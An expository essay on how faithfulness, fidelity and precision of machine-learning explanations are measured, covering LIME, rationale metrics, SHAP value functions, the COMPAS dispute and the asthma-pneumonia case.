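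LIME can also miss differences between inputs that its simplified representation leaves out. If the input to *g* records only which words a document contains, two documents with the same words in a different order get the same explanation, even if the model classifies them differently. The altered copies may also be unlike any real input. A developer can exploit this by wrapping a biased classifier in code that detects the copies.

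### Removing and changing inputs

Some explanations select a few inputs as the ones that mattered. For a text classifier, this might be a handful of words, which researchers call a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for rationales in 2020. Both start from *s*(*x*), the probability that the model gives to its chosen class for the full text *x*:

> sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(the selected words alone)
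>
> comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(the text without the selected words)

Low sufficiency scores are good because they mean the selected words support the output almost as strongly as the full text does. High comprehensiveness scores are good because they mean the output depended on those words.

A rationale can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives a film review a 95% probability of being positive, and the review contains both "superb" and "delightful", either of which would be enough for 93%. The rationale "superb" has an excellent sufficiency of 0.02. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.02, which is poor, because "delightful" keeps the probability at 93% when "superb" is removed. Both scores are correct, since "superb" was enough for the output but the output didn't depend on it.

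Because lower sufficiency scores are better, omitting evidence against the prediction can improve a rationale's score. If a model gives "superb but far too long" an 80% chance of being positive and gives "superb" alone 99%, the sufficiency of "superb" is −0.19, which is better than the complete review's score of 0. One of the other measures that Shanklin and colleagues examine avoids this by perturbing the inputs outside the explanation and penalizing any change in the output, whether up or down.

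The length of a rationale also affects its scores. A rationale that contains every word has a sufficiency of exactly zero, and deleting it removes all the evidence, so only rationales of similar length can be compared fairly. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over rationales of several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. A harder problem is that the model wasn't trained on texts with half their words missing. Its output may change because the text is unfamiliar rather than because the missing words were important.

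*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests a stronger claim, that a feature attribution predicts how far the model's score will move. The analyst specifies a range of changes *I* to the input. For each change, the analyst multiplies every attribution by the amount its input changed, adds up the results, and compares this prediction with what the model does:

> infidelity = average over changes *I* of (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

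Here *φ* is the list of attributions, and lower infidelity is better. Doubling every attribution would change the infidelity but not the faithfulness correlation, a related measure that depends only on how closely larger attributions go with larger changes in the model's output.

Shanklin and colleagues use a small artificial model with four inputs to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another. The model's score is 20 with all four present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table gives the results for three attributions. The two highest-rated inputs in each attribution are its rationale, and infidelity is tested by removing one input at a time.

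| Attributions to inputs 1–4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best of the three on one measure. The first has a perfect infidelity score because it gives the exact change in the model's score when each input is removed alone. But its values imply that removing inputs 3 and 4 together will lower the score by 3, when the real drop is 19. The infidelity test doesn't detect this error because it never removes two inputs at once. In the table, the comprehensiveness of inputs 1 and 2 equals the sufficiency of inputs 3 and 4. Both are 14 because both come from running the model on inputs 3 and 4 alone. A rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness when the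 inputs it leaves out would make a poor rationale by the sufficiency measure.

The choice between such measures can have legal consequences. When US lenders refuse credit, they must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant, dividing the difference in their risk scores among the factors, and giving the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

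Shanklin and colleagues describe a case where this goes wrong. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each half of the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or enquiries would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

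Testing one factor at a time doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one of them changes nothing, so the test identifies neither as a cause. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a reference applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement for the bank's ranking, but they think someone who only just qualified would be a better reference, since the notice should show people where they fell short.

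### Applying one explanation to many inputs

People who read an explanation of one decision often assume that it holds for similar cases. Dasgupta and colleagues turn that assumption into two measures, which compare the model's outputs across real inputs and so need no artificial ones:

> consistency = share of inputs with the same explanation that also get the same output
>
> sufficiency = share of inputs to which the explanation applies that also get the same output

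A model that identifies landscapes might explain "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency covers only pictures for which the model gives that explanation. Sufficiency also covers pictures that contain a zebra but have another explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". DeYoung and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a different measure, which tests a cut-down copy of a single input.

Consistency is a form of output fidelity. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that it equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanations and guesses the model's outputs in proportion to how often each output occurs with each explanation. Explanations can therefore be consistent even if they only encode the output. For example, a lender that printed "because of your income" on every approval and "because of your address" on every refusal would have perfect consistency, whatever information its model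 used.

Both measures fail when explanations are too detailed to recur. Dasgupta and colleagues tested several ways of highlighting words in film reviews to explain a linear classifier. Highlighting the word with the largest weight scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency, while always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Highlighting the whole review has a true score of 1 on both measures, but it scored zero because no two reviews were identical and the estimate gives no credit to an explanation that occurs only once. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that other estimates can have the same problem, because two explanation methods can give identical explanations on every finite sample even though one has perfect scores and the other scores 0.5.

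Making explanations coarser can solve the problem. SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, has perfect consistency by construction. But on a data set about people's incomes, its estimated consistency was only 0.02, because almost every explanation was a unique list of numbers. After Dasgupta and colleagues coarsened the numbers, the estimate rose to 0.95. The finer detail made the explanations more precise but left the researchers with almost nothing to test them against.

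### Why matching outputs does not reveal the process

SHAP's good score also shows that matching a model's outputs can prove little. Balagopalan and colleagues found no differences in SHAP's output fidelity between demographic groups when it used all of the model's inputs. It was certain to match the model for everyone because its numbers add up to the model's output. Numbers that credited the entire output to one input chosen at random would also add up to that output.

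A dispute about COMPAS, a secret commercial formula, shows why fidelity matters. US courts use COMPAS scores in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, collected the scores, age, gender, race and criminal history of thousands of people and fitted a linear model to the scores. Race had a statistically significant effect in that model even after adjustment for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depends on race.

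Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that ProPublica's linear model was a surrogate, and a surrogate need not use the same inputs as the original model. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race as a substitute for effects of age and criminal history that it has failed to capture. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age.

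A small invented example shows how a curve in one input can look like an effect of another. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and is 9 at age 20, 3 at age 40 and 3 at age 60. Everyone in group A is 40. Half of group B are 20 and half are 60. An analyst fits this linear model to the scores:

> predicted score = 3 − 0.15 × (age − 40) + 3 if the person is in group B

The linear model predicts 3 for everyone in group A, 9 for young people in group B and 3 for old people in group B. These predictions all match the real score, so its output fidelity is perfect. But it adds three points for being in group B, which the real score ignores. No amount of data on people like these would expose the mistake. The analyst would need to test someone different, such as a 20-year-old in group A, for whom the linear model predicts 6 and the real score is 9.

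*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) describes an attempt to isolate how COMPAS depends on age. Machine-learning models then predicted COMPAS scores equally well with or without race as an input. This undermines ProPublica's inference that COMPAS depends on race, but it doesn't prove the opposite, since a model can sometimes infer race from the other inputs and COMPAS itself remains secret. Rudin claims only that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Whether the scores are fair to Black and white defendants is a separate question, because a formula can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input.

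Rudin recommends calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would suit ProPublica's linear model, which described how scores varied between groups of people but could not show which inputs produced the scores.

Measures that change inputs reveal more about the model's process, because they can show which inputs the model responds to. But all eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse use only the model's outputs, so they can't show what happens between input and output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the procedures inside neural networks. A network calculates in successive stages, called layers. An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that the intermediate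 values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own, over a specified range of inputs. The paper contrasts this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

Two ways of checking whether a number is divisible by 6 illustrate the difference. One checks whether the number is even and divisible by 3. The other divides by 6 and checks whether the remainder is zero. They always give the same answer, so each is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but their intermediate values differ.

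This standard requires an explanation detailed enough to supply values for every layer, which rules out feature attributions and rules like "it approves incomes above 30,000". Someone also has to decide how the explanation's terms translate into the network's numbers, and how close the match must be. Even if the explanation matches at every layer, the network may compute a value that its later layers don't use. Researchers can test for this with interchange interventions, in which they replace a value and observe the effect on the output.

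### Reasons that a language model writes

The reasons a language model writes for its own answer may not describe what happened inside it, even if they read like a direct report. People in the choice-blindness studies similarly gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. An analyst can test a written reason by changing the input. Suppose a language model declines a loan application and writes that the income was too low. The analyst raises the income, leaves every other word alone and runs the model again. If it still declines after large increases, low income did not decide the outcome. The analyst can also change something the written reasons don't mention, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. If that changes the decision and the new reasons still don't mention it, they leave out something the model used.

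The same ambiguities arise in tests of a model's written reasons. If an application contains two grounds for refusal, each sufficient by itself, removing the one the model cited does not change the decision, even if the model used it. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the analyst has to run each version many times and compare how often the decision changes. Passing these tests shows that the answer depends on the input named in the written reason, but the intermediate steps the reason describes could still be invented.

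### New inputs and different groups

Since every measure relies on comparison points, a high score holds only for inputs like the ones tested. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of brackets of 20 kinds, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. They then simplified the part of each network that determines which earlier bracket it uses, by reducing that part's internal values to fewer dimensions, as researchers often do to make a network easier to interpret.

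With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it. An analyst who relied on the simplified network would have predicted errors that the original did not make.

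Another simplification produced the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues restricted the network's attention to the bracket with the highest attention score, instead of letting it spread. This version closely matched the original on every test except strings with deeper nesting than in training. On those, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better, so an analyst relying on the simplification would have overestimated the original's accuracy. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

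They attribute the failures on new patterns to squeezing the values, which keeps coarse distinctions and loses fine ones. For example, the simplified network could still distinguish odd from even bracket depths. That may be enough for familiar strings, but the original network used finer distinctions to process new ones. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help, although features that the network represents only weakly could still disappear.

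Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on Java and three other languages. Agreement between the original and simplified networks was consistently lower on the new languages. Simplifying one component, which helps to repeat names from earlier in the code, had the largest effect. Agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no difference for Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

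These comparisons count only the characters that the original network predicted correctly, so they don't show whether the simplified networks reproduce its mistakes, where Towell and Shavlik's rules did worst. The networks were also small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

The ranking of explanation methods can also change with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two populations with different proportions of high earners and compared four methods. Anchors, which gives rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the model will nearly always make this prediction", had the highest consistency in one population, at 0.93. SHAP had the highest in the other, at 0.89. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that an explanation of an animal classifier could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

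Average fidelity across a population can hide large differences between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues measured these differences on four data sets, covering incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each data set, they trained a neural network and a simpler model, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, decision trees and a type of additive model. Overall fidelity was above 85%, but when LIME explained the neural network for bar exams, fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21 percentage points below the average. On the reoffending data, LIME's fidelity differed between racial groups by at most 2.4 points.

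On the income data, LIME's fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and fidelity for the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the overall average. These figures imply that the worse-served sex made up about two-thirds of the people in the data. Poor explanations can therefore affect majorities as well as minorities, as Balagopalan and colleagues also note.

Such differences can distort how fair a model looks. If the neighbourhood that accounted for all 50 of the invented lender's mismatches had 200 applicants, the income rule's fidelity there would be only 75%, and the rule would make the neighbourhood's approval rate look 25 points higher than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general result:

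> gap between groups in the surrogate's average output − gap in the model's average output = gap in the surrogate's average error

These errors are signed, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the income data, LIME's average error differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, although its fidelity differed by 20.6 points. Its explanations would have given nearly the right figure for the gap between men's and women's average predictions. An auditor who checked only that gap would not have noticed that the explanations were much less reliable for one sex.

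Balagopalan and colleagues tried to make fidelity more equal across groups. A version of LIME that gave extra weight to the examples it had first got wrong reduced the differences for neural networks on three of the four data sets, although some remained. Balancing the groups in the training data for decision trees usually did not help, and once made the difference substantially larger. When LIME and SHAP could use fewer inputs, which made their explanations shorter, the differences in fidelity between groups tended to grow, and SHAP lost its guarantee of a perfect match with the model.

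## Feature attributions: describing the model or describing the data

SHAP takes its rule for dividing a model's output among the inputs from the Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out a team's earnings among its players. For a model, the players are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the output for one person and the average output. The calculation reveals that person's inputs one at a time and notes how far each one moves the expected output. Because the movement depends on the order, it averages over every possible order:

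> attribution of input *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(inputs revealed before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(inputs revealed before *i*)]

Here *v*(*S*), the value function, is the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that this is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares are added too.

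Most models can't run with an input missing, so the analyst fills in the unknown values many times and averages the outputs. With *independent draws*, the analyst takes the unknown values from random people in the data, regardless of the known values. With *conditional draws*, the analyst takes them only from people who share the known values. If a lender's analyst knows only that an applicant is 20 years old, independent draws will sometimes give her 30 years of employment, but conditional draws won't because they come only from other 20-year-olds. Papers call Shapley values computed with independent draws interventional, marginal or off-manifold, and those computed with conditional draws observational or on-manifold.

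### A model that ignores one of its inputs

Suppose a model has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. Both inputs are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For one person, both inputs equal 2, so the output is 2.

With nothing known, the expected output is 0. Once *x*₁ is known, the expected output is 2, whether or not *x*₂ is also known. The choice of draws matters only when *x*₂ is known and *x*₁ isn't. With independent draws, *x*₁ averages 0, as it does overall. With conditional draws, it averages what it does among people whose *x*₂ is 2, which for these distributions is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

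| Order | Input | Credit with independent draws | Credit with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, then *x*₂ | *x*₁ | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| | *x*₂ | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| *x*₂, then *x*₁ | *x*₂ | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1.8 − 0 = 1.8 |
| | *x*₁ | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 |
| **Average** | *x*₁ | **2** | **1.1** |
| | *x*₂ | **0** | **0.9** |

Both sets of attributions add up to 2, but conditional draws assign 45% of that total to an input the model never uses. If the analyst had left *x*₂ off the list of inputs to explain, *x*₁ would have received the full 2 under either method, although the model would be the same.

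Conditional attributions can look even stranger when the output is exactly average, as it is for someone with an *x*₁ of 0 and an *x*₂ of 2. Independent draws give both inputs a credit of 0, but conditional draws give *x*₂ a credit of 0.9 and *x*₁ a credit of −0.9, because an observer who saw *x*₂ would expect a high output and then find *x*₁ lower than expected. These credits are a sensible account of what an observer learns from each input, but they describe poorly what the model does with it.

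This only appears to break the condition that a player who never contributes gets nothing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the condition applies to the value function, not the model. Under conditional draws, revealing *x*₂ first raises the value function by 1.8, so *x*₂ counts as a contributor.

### The case for independent draws

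Janzing and colleagues argue that "how much did this input contribute to the output?" is a causal question about a computer program. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers someone feeds into the program. Age and employment history are correlated in the world, but an analyst can type in a different age and leave the employment history unchanged. The resulting change in the output is the effect of that input, and the analyst can measure it with independent draws. "Cause" here means only a cause of the program's output, so the method requires no assumptions about what causes people to default on loans.

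Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, used conditional draws in their theory and approximated them with independent draws in their software. Janzing and colleagues think the independent draws were right, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation with better conditional estimates made it worse.

Janzing and colleagues' experiments support their view less than their argument does. They used linear models and defined the correct attribution for each input as its coefficient multiplied by its difference from the average. Attributions from independent draws came closer to this value than attributions from conditional draws, but for a linear model, independent draws produce exactly this formula. The experiments therefore measured how far attributions from conditional draws differ from the answer they already preferred.

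### The case for conditional draws

The main objection to independent draws is that they involve running the model on inputs that could never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this by replacing some pixels of a handwritten digit with pixels from other digits. The results look like noise. A network trained only on real digits may give any output for such images, and independent draws make those outputs part of the explanation.

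In an extreme version of the two-input example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal. The formulas *x*₁, *x*₂ and 10*x*₁ − 9*x*₂ then give identical outputs for every real person, so only the training method's built-in biases can favor one over another. For someone with both inputs at 2, independent draws give the third formula attributions of 20 and −18, while conditional draws give 1 and 1 for all three formulas. A defender of independent draws can reply that 20 and −18 are correct, since a typing error in *x*₁ would change the output by ten times the size of the error. That matters to someone who maintains the program, but hardly at all to someone who wants to know what the inputs indicate about the outcome.

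Frye and colleagues also tested both methods on artificial data, with 10,000 points of 20 numbers each. In a normal point, all 20 numbers were noisy copies of the same value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five numbers copied the opposite value from the rest. They trained a detector that classified every point correctly, and counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five numbers received the five largest attributions. Independent draws gave wrong explanations for a quarter of outliers with very little noise and for two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional draws did far better. Independent draws failed because mixing numbers from a "0" point into a "1" point creates new outliers.

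This test has the same weakness as Janzing and colleagues' experiments, but in the other direction. Frye and colleagues based the reference answer on how they generated the data, and didn't check which numbers the detector relied on. An outlier is a mismatch between five numbers and the other fifteen, so a detector could reasonably respond to both groups.

Their most worrying example concerns sex discrimination. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its prediction when someone's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people. The attribution for sex fell to zero with independent draws but stayed about the same with conditional draws.

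The zero is still true of the program, because changing only the recorded sex no longer changes the output. But it would mislead a regulator who took it to mean that the model treats men and women alike. Conditional draws don't settle that question either, because they would give sex some credit in almost any model whose inputs correlate with sex, including one that uses only income. In the dispute over COMPAS, for instance, conditional draws could have credited race whether or not the formula used it. A regulator who wants to know whether outputs differ between groups can compare the outputs directly.

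Conditional draws also need an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another, and few data sets contain enough people who share any given combination of values. Frye and colleagues' more accurate solution trains a second network to predict the model's output from partial inputs. That network is a surrogate and can be wrong. On survey data about drug use, its mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0436. They could not calculate the lowest possible value for their three other data sets, so it is unknown how close the second network came on those.

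### Loans and leukaemia genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither method is right in general. They say the choice depends on what the analyst wants to learn, because independent draws are "true to the model" and conditional draws are "true to the data". They support this with one application of each kind.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then changed up to ten of them to their average values, one by one from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent draws. This was bound to happen because the log odds in a logistic regression are a sum of separate contributions, and each independent attribution is exactly the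 amount by which that sum changes when the feature is set to its average. Conditional draws did worse because they produced attributions for features that the model barely used, and changing those had little effect. The experiment shows that the choice matters to applicants, but not that they could make the changes or that making them would improve their real chances of repaying.

For the second application, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. If it kept the wrong gene, independent draws gave no credit to the right one. Conditional draws shared the credit across the group,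 and their top-ranked genes included more of the 40 than those from independent draws, whatever the length of the list.

Sharing credit also favors genes that do nothing except correlate with one that matters. That is acceptable when choosing genes to test in the laboratory, where a false lead wastes one experiment, but it would be a poor basis for announcing which genes affect the drug. Chen and colleagues got similar results another way, by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated inputs, and explaining it with independent draws. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop.

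Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the list of inputs to explain, conditional draws gave it credit and reduced the credit given to the others. They say this could help find inputs that stand in for a sensitive one, but note that an ordinary correlation analysis can do the same. For most explanations, where the aim is to explain the model itself, they recommend independent draws.

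### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers accept that the two methods answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods, says the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice. It recommends independent draws for debugging and conditional draws for measuring how well inputs predict under the observed data. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about attributions of zero, whose meaning depends entirely on the value function. Readers therefore can't interpret a published zero unless its authors state which draws they used.

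Software has moved towards independent draws. They are the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Conditional methods exist, but the packages the paper reviews don't give confidence intervals with established coverage for their conditional results. The paper aims to provide such intervals.

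TreeSHAP also has an older option that fills in unknown inputs by following the branches of the trees. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that track students' learning, describes this option as roughly true to the data because it reflects the conditional distribution as the trees represent it. But Frye and colleagues had earlier found that its results on the drug-use data resembled those from independent draws, so an analyst who selects it to get conditional attributions may not get them.

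Unrealistic inputs are a more serious problem when inputs are tightly linked. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that for most dynamical systems, such as simplified models of the atmosphere, drawing inputs independently will typically produce impossible states. As a compromise, some researchers have tried changing inputs independently and discarding unrealistic combinations. *RelShap* (2026) points out that the explanation may then depend on the quality of the classifier used to identify those combinations.

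Sometimes the analyst has no choice. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from a data set and a model's predictions without access to the model, so it can't run the model on new combinations of inputs and can only be true to the data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) asked analysts to rate several variants, and they found the clearest was one that draws every unknown input separately, which produces even more unrealistic combinations than ordinary independent draws. Clarity is a reason to use a method only if the method also gives readers the information they need.

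A few critics reject the whole approach. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models whose SHAP scores give credit to irrelevant inputs, give none to relevant ones or rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. Conditional draws are known to give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. A more basic limit remains however the draws are made, because a Shapley attribution reduces the model's behaviour on every combination of known and unknown inputs to one number per input, and very different models can have the same numbers.

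### Asthma and pneumonia

An explanation that is true to the data can still support a false conclusion about the world. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule could have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

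The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

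Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model on one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. The model adds up separate scores for 46 features and ten pairs of features. Anyone can read those scores from a graph, so the explanation matches the model exactly. The model distinguished patients who died from survivors slightly better than every other method they compared. It too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

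So the model matched the data well and the explanation matched the model exactly, but "asthma protects people with pneumonia" is false. The recorded deaths happened under the care each patient received, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. Changing the draws in a Shapley calculation wouldn't help. Independent draws would correctly show that the model lowers its prediction for asthma, and conditional draws would probably give asthma a negative attribution too, since patients with asthma did die less often.

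Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care, and the asthma pattern is right for that purpose. For treatment decisions, Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma score or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Since the pattern is real in the records, the repaired model will probably match them slightly less well, and anyone who judged by accuracy alone would prefer the original model, even though it is dangerous for treatment decisions.

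In the data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the model's graph shows a score for every rate in that range. The graph describes the model faithfully, but those scores are not evidence about patients.

### Errors from the model and errors from the explanation

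In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) trace many disputes about explanation methods to a confusion between two goals, model audit and scientific inference. A model audit checks the model against known facts or standards. An auditor may have good reason to test impossible inputs, because the audit is about the model's behaviour. Scientific inference uses the model to learn about the world, so results from impossible inputs are misleading. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that inference generally needs conditional methods.

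They illustrate inference with the grades of students in Portugal. The question is what maths grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese. A neural network predicts maths grades from all the recorded attributes of each student, and the analyst averages its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade. If the network were the best possible predictor from those attributes, and the analyst had unlimited data to average over, the result would be exactly right. In practice there are two errors:

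> model error = distance between the best possible model's answer and the actual model's answer
>
> estimation error = distance between the actual model's answer and the analyst's estimate of it

Suppose the best possible model would give an average of 12 for some group of students, the actual network gives 11, and the analyst, who has only a sample, estimates 10.5. The model error is 1 and the estimation error is 0.5. The estimation error is a lack of fidelity, and the analyst can reduce it by running the network on more students. This brings the estimate closer to 11 but leaves the model error at 1.

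In Freiesleben and colleagues' example, most of the uncertainty came from model error. Their results were reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, on a scale of 0 to 20, and much less reliable outside that range, where the data included few students. To build an interval that covers both errors, researchers must assume that the training procedure would produce the best possible model on average, which nobody can test. Many published intervals cover less. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that when researchers test Shapley values across many people while holding the trained model fixed, their results leave out the uncertainty in the model. The interval may then be narrow even though other training data would have produced a different model.

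A model's accuracy doesn't measure its model error. If the recorded attributes contain little information about maths grades, even the best possible model will predict them badly, but an analyst can still learn from it how the two grades are related. Conversely, in the asthma example, more patients and a better model would reduce both errors, but asthma would still appear to lower the risk of death because patients with asthma did die less often.

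Freiesleben and colleagues' procedure would catch this mistake before any calculation, at the step where researchers check whether even the best possible model could answer their question. A model trained to predict outcomes represents associations. It can help show how maths grades vary with Portuguese grades, but in general it can't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths.

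Averaging a model's predictions over independent draws of the other inputs does give an input's real causal effect on an outcome if the data include the right common causes of both and the model is close to the best possible. But only someone who already knows enough about the causes to tell that these conditions hold can use independent draws to reach a conclusion about the world as well as the model. The pneumonia records couldn't show what would have happened to patients with asthma if hospitals had sent them home, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care to find out.

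## Precision: how much an explanation commits itself to

A Shapley attribution can be correct and still leave many possibilities open, and some correct explanations rule out more than others. Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 24%. "The risk is between 20% and 30%" and "the risk is between 10% and 60%" are both true of the model, but the narrower range rules out more.

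The wider range is safer to state. It is true whenever the narrower range is true, and also when the model's figure is 15% or 50%, so it is at least as likely to be true. The same holds for any statement that follows from another. An analyst who wanted only to avoid saying something false would widen the range to 0–100%, or not explain the model at all.

An explanation can cover very few inputs and still have high output fidelity if the analyst counts only the inputs it covers. The rule "it approves incomes above 30,000" matches the invented lender's model for 95% of applicants. If the analyst excludes everyone who earns between 25,000 and 35,000, the figure rises to 100%, and it stays there even if only one applicant is left.

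### Definitions from Bayesian statistics

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat an explanation as a source of probabilities, one for every possible set of observations. They then define two quantities:

> accuracy = P(observations | explanation)
>
> precision = average of log P(observations | explanation)

Accuracy in this sense is the probability the explanation assigned to what researchers observed. When the observations are a model's outputs, this accuracy measures output fidelity. Precision is how much the explanation's predictions concentrate on a small part of the possible outcomes.

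Their example is a dropped object. One explanation is that it falls to the ground because of gravity. A more precise one is that objects accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8 metres per second squared, with slight variations for altitude and latitude. The more precise explanation is easier to refute because it rules out every other rate. A feather drifting down through the air contradicts it, but not the vaguer explanation.

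The more precise version no longer mentions gravity, so it is more definite about the motion and less informative about the cause. Precision is always relative to a set of outcomes that someone has to choose. The explanations "the lender's model uses income" and "the lender's model uses occupation, which correlates with income" could give identical probabilities for the decisions on 1,000 past applicants. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to add other outcomes, such as the model's decision after someone gets a pay rise in the same job.

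A vague explanation scores badly on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's accuracy measure. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, so an explanation that spreads them widely gives little to each. Suppose one explanation predicts ten decisions with certainty and another gives even odds on each. The definite explanation is more likely to be proved wrong, but if all ten predictions are right, the observations are 1,024 times as probable under it, which is strong evidence for it over the vague one.

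Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) had already split precision into two parts in *From Probability to Consilience*. Power is how definite an explanation is about each observation separately, and unification is how far it links observations together. For example, an explanation might give each of two applicants even odds of acceptance and include the claim that the model always treats them alike. That claim leaves each decision as uncertain as before but reduces the possible outcomes for the pair from four to two, so the extra precision is all unification.

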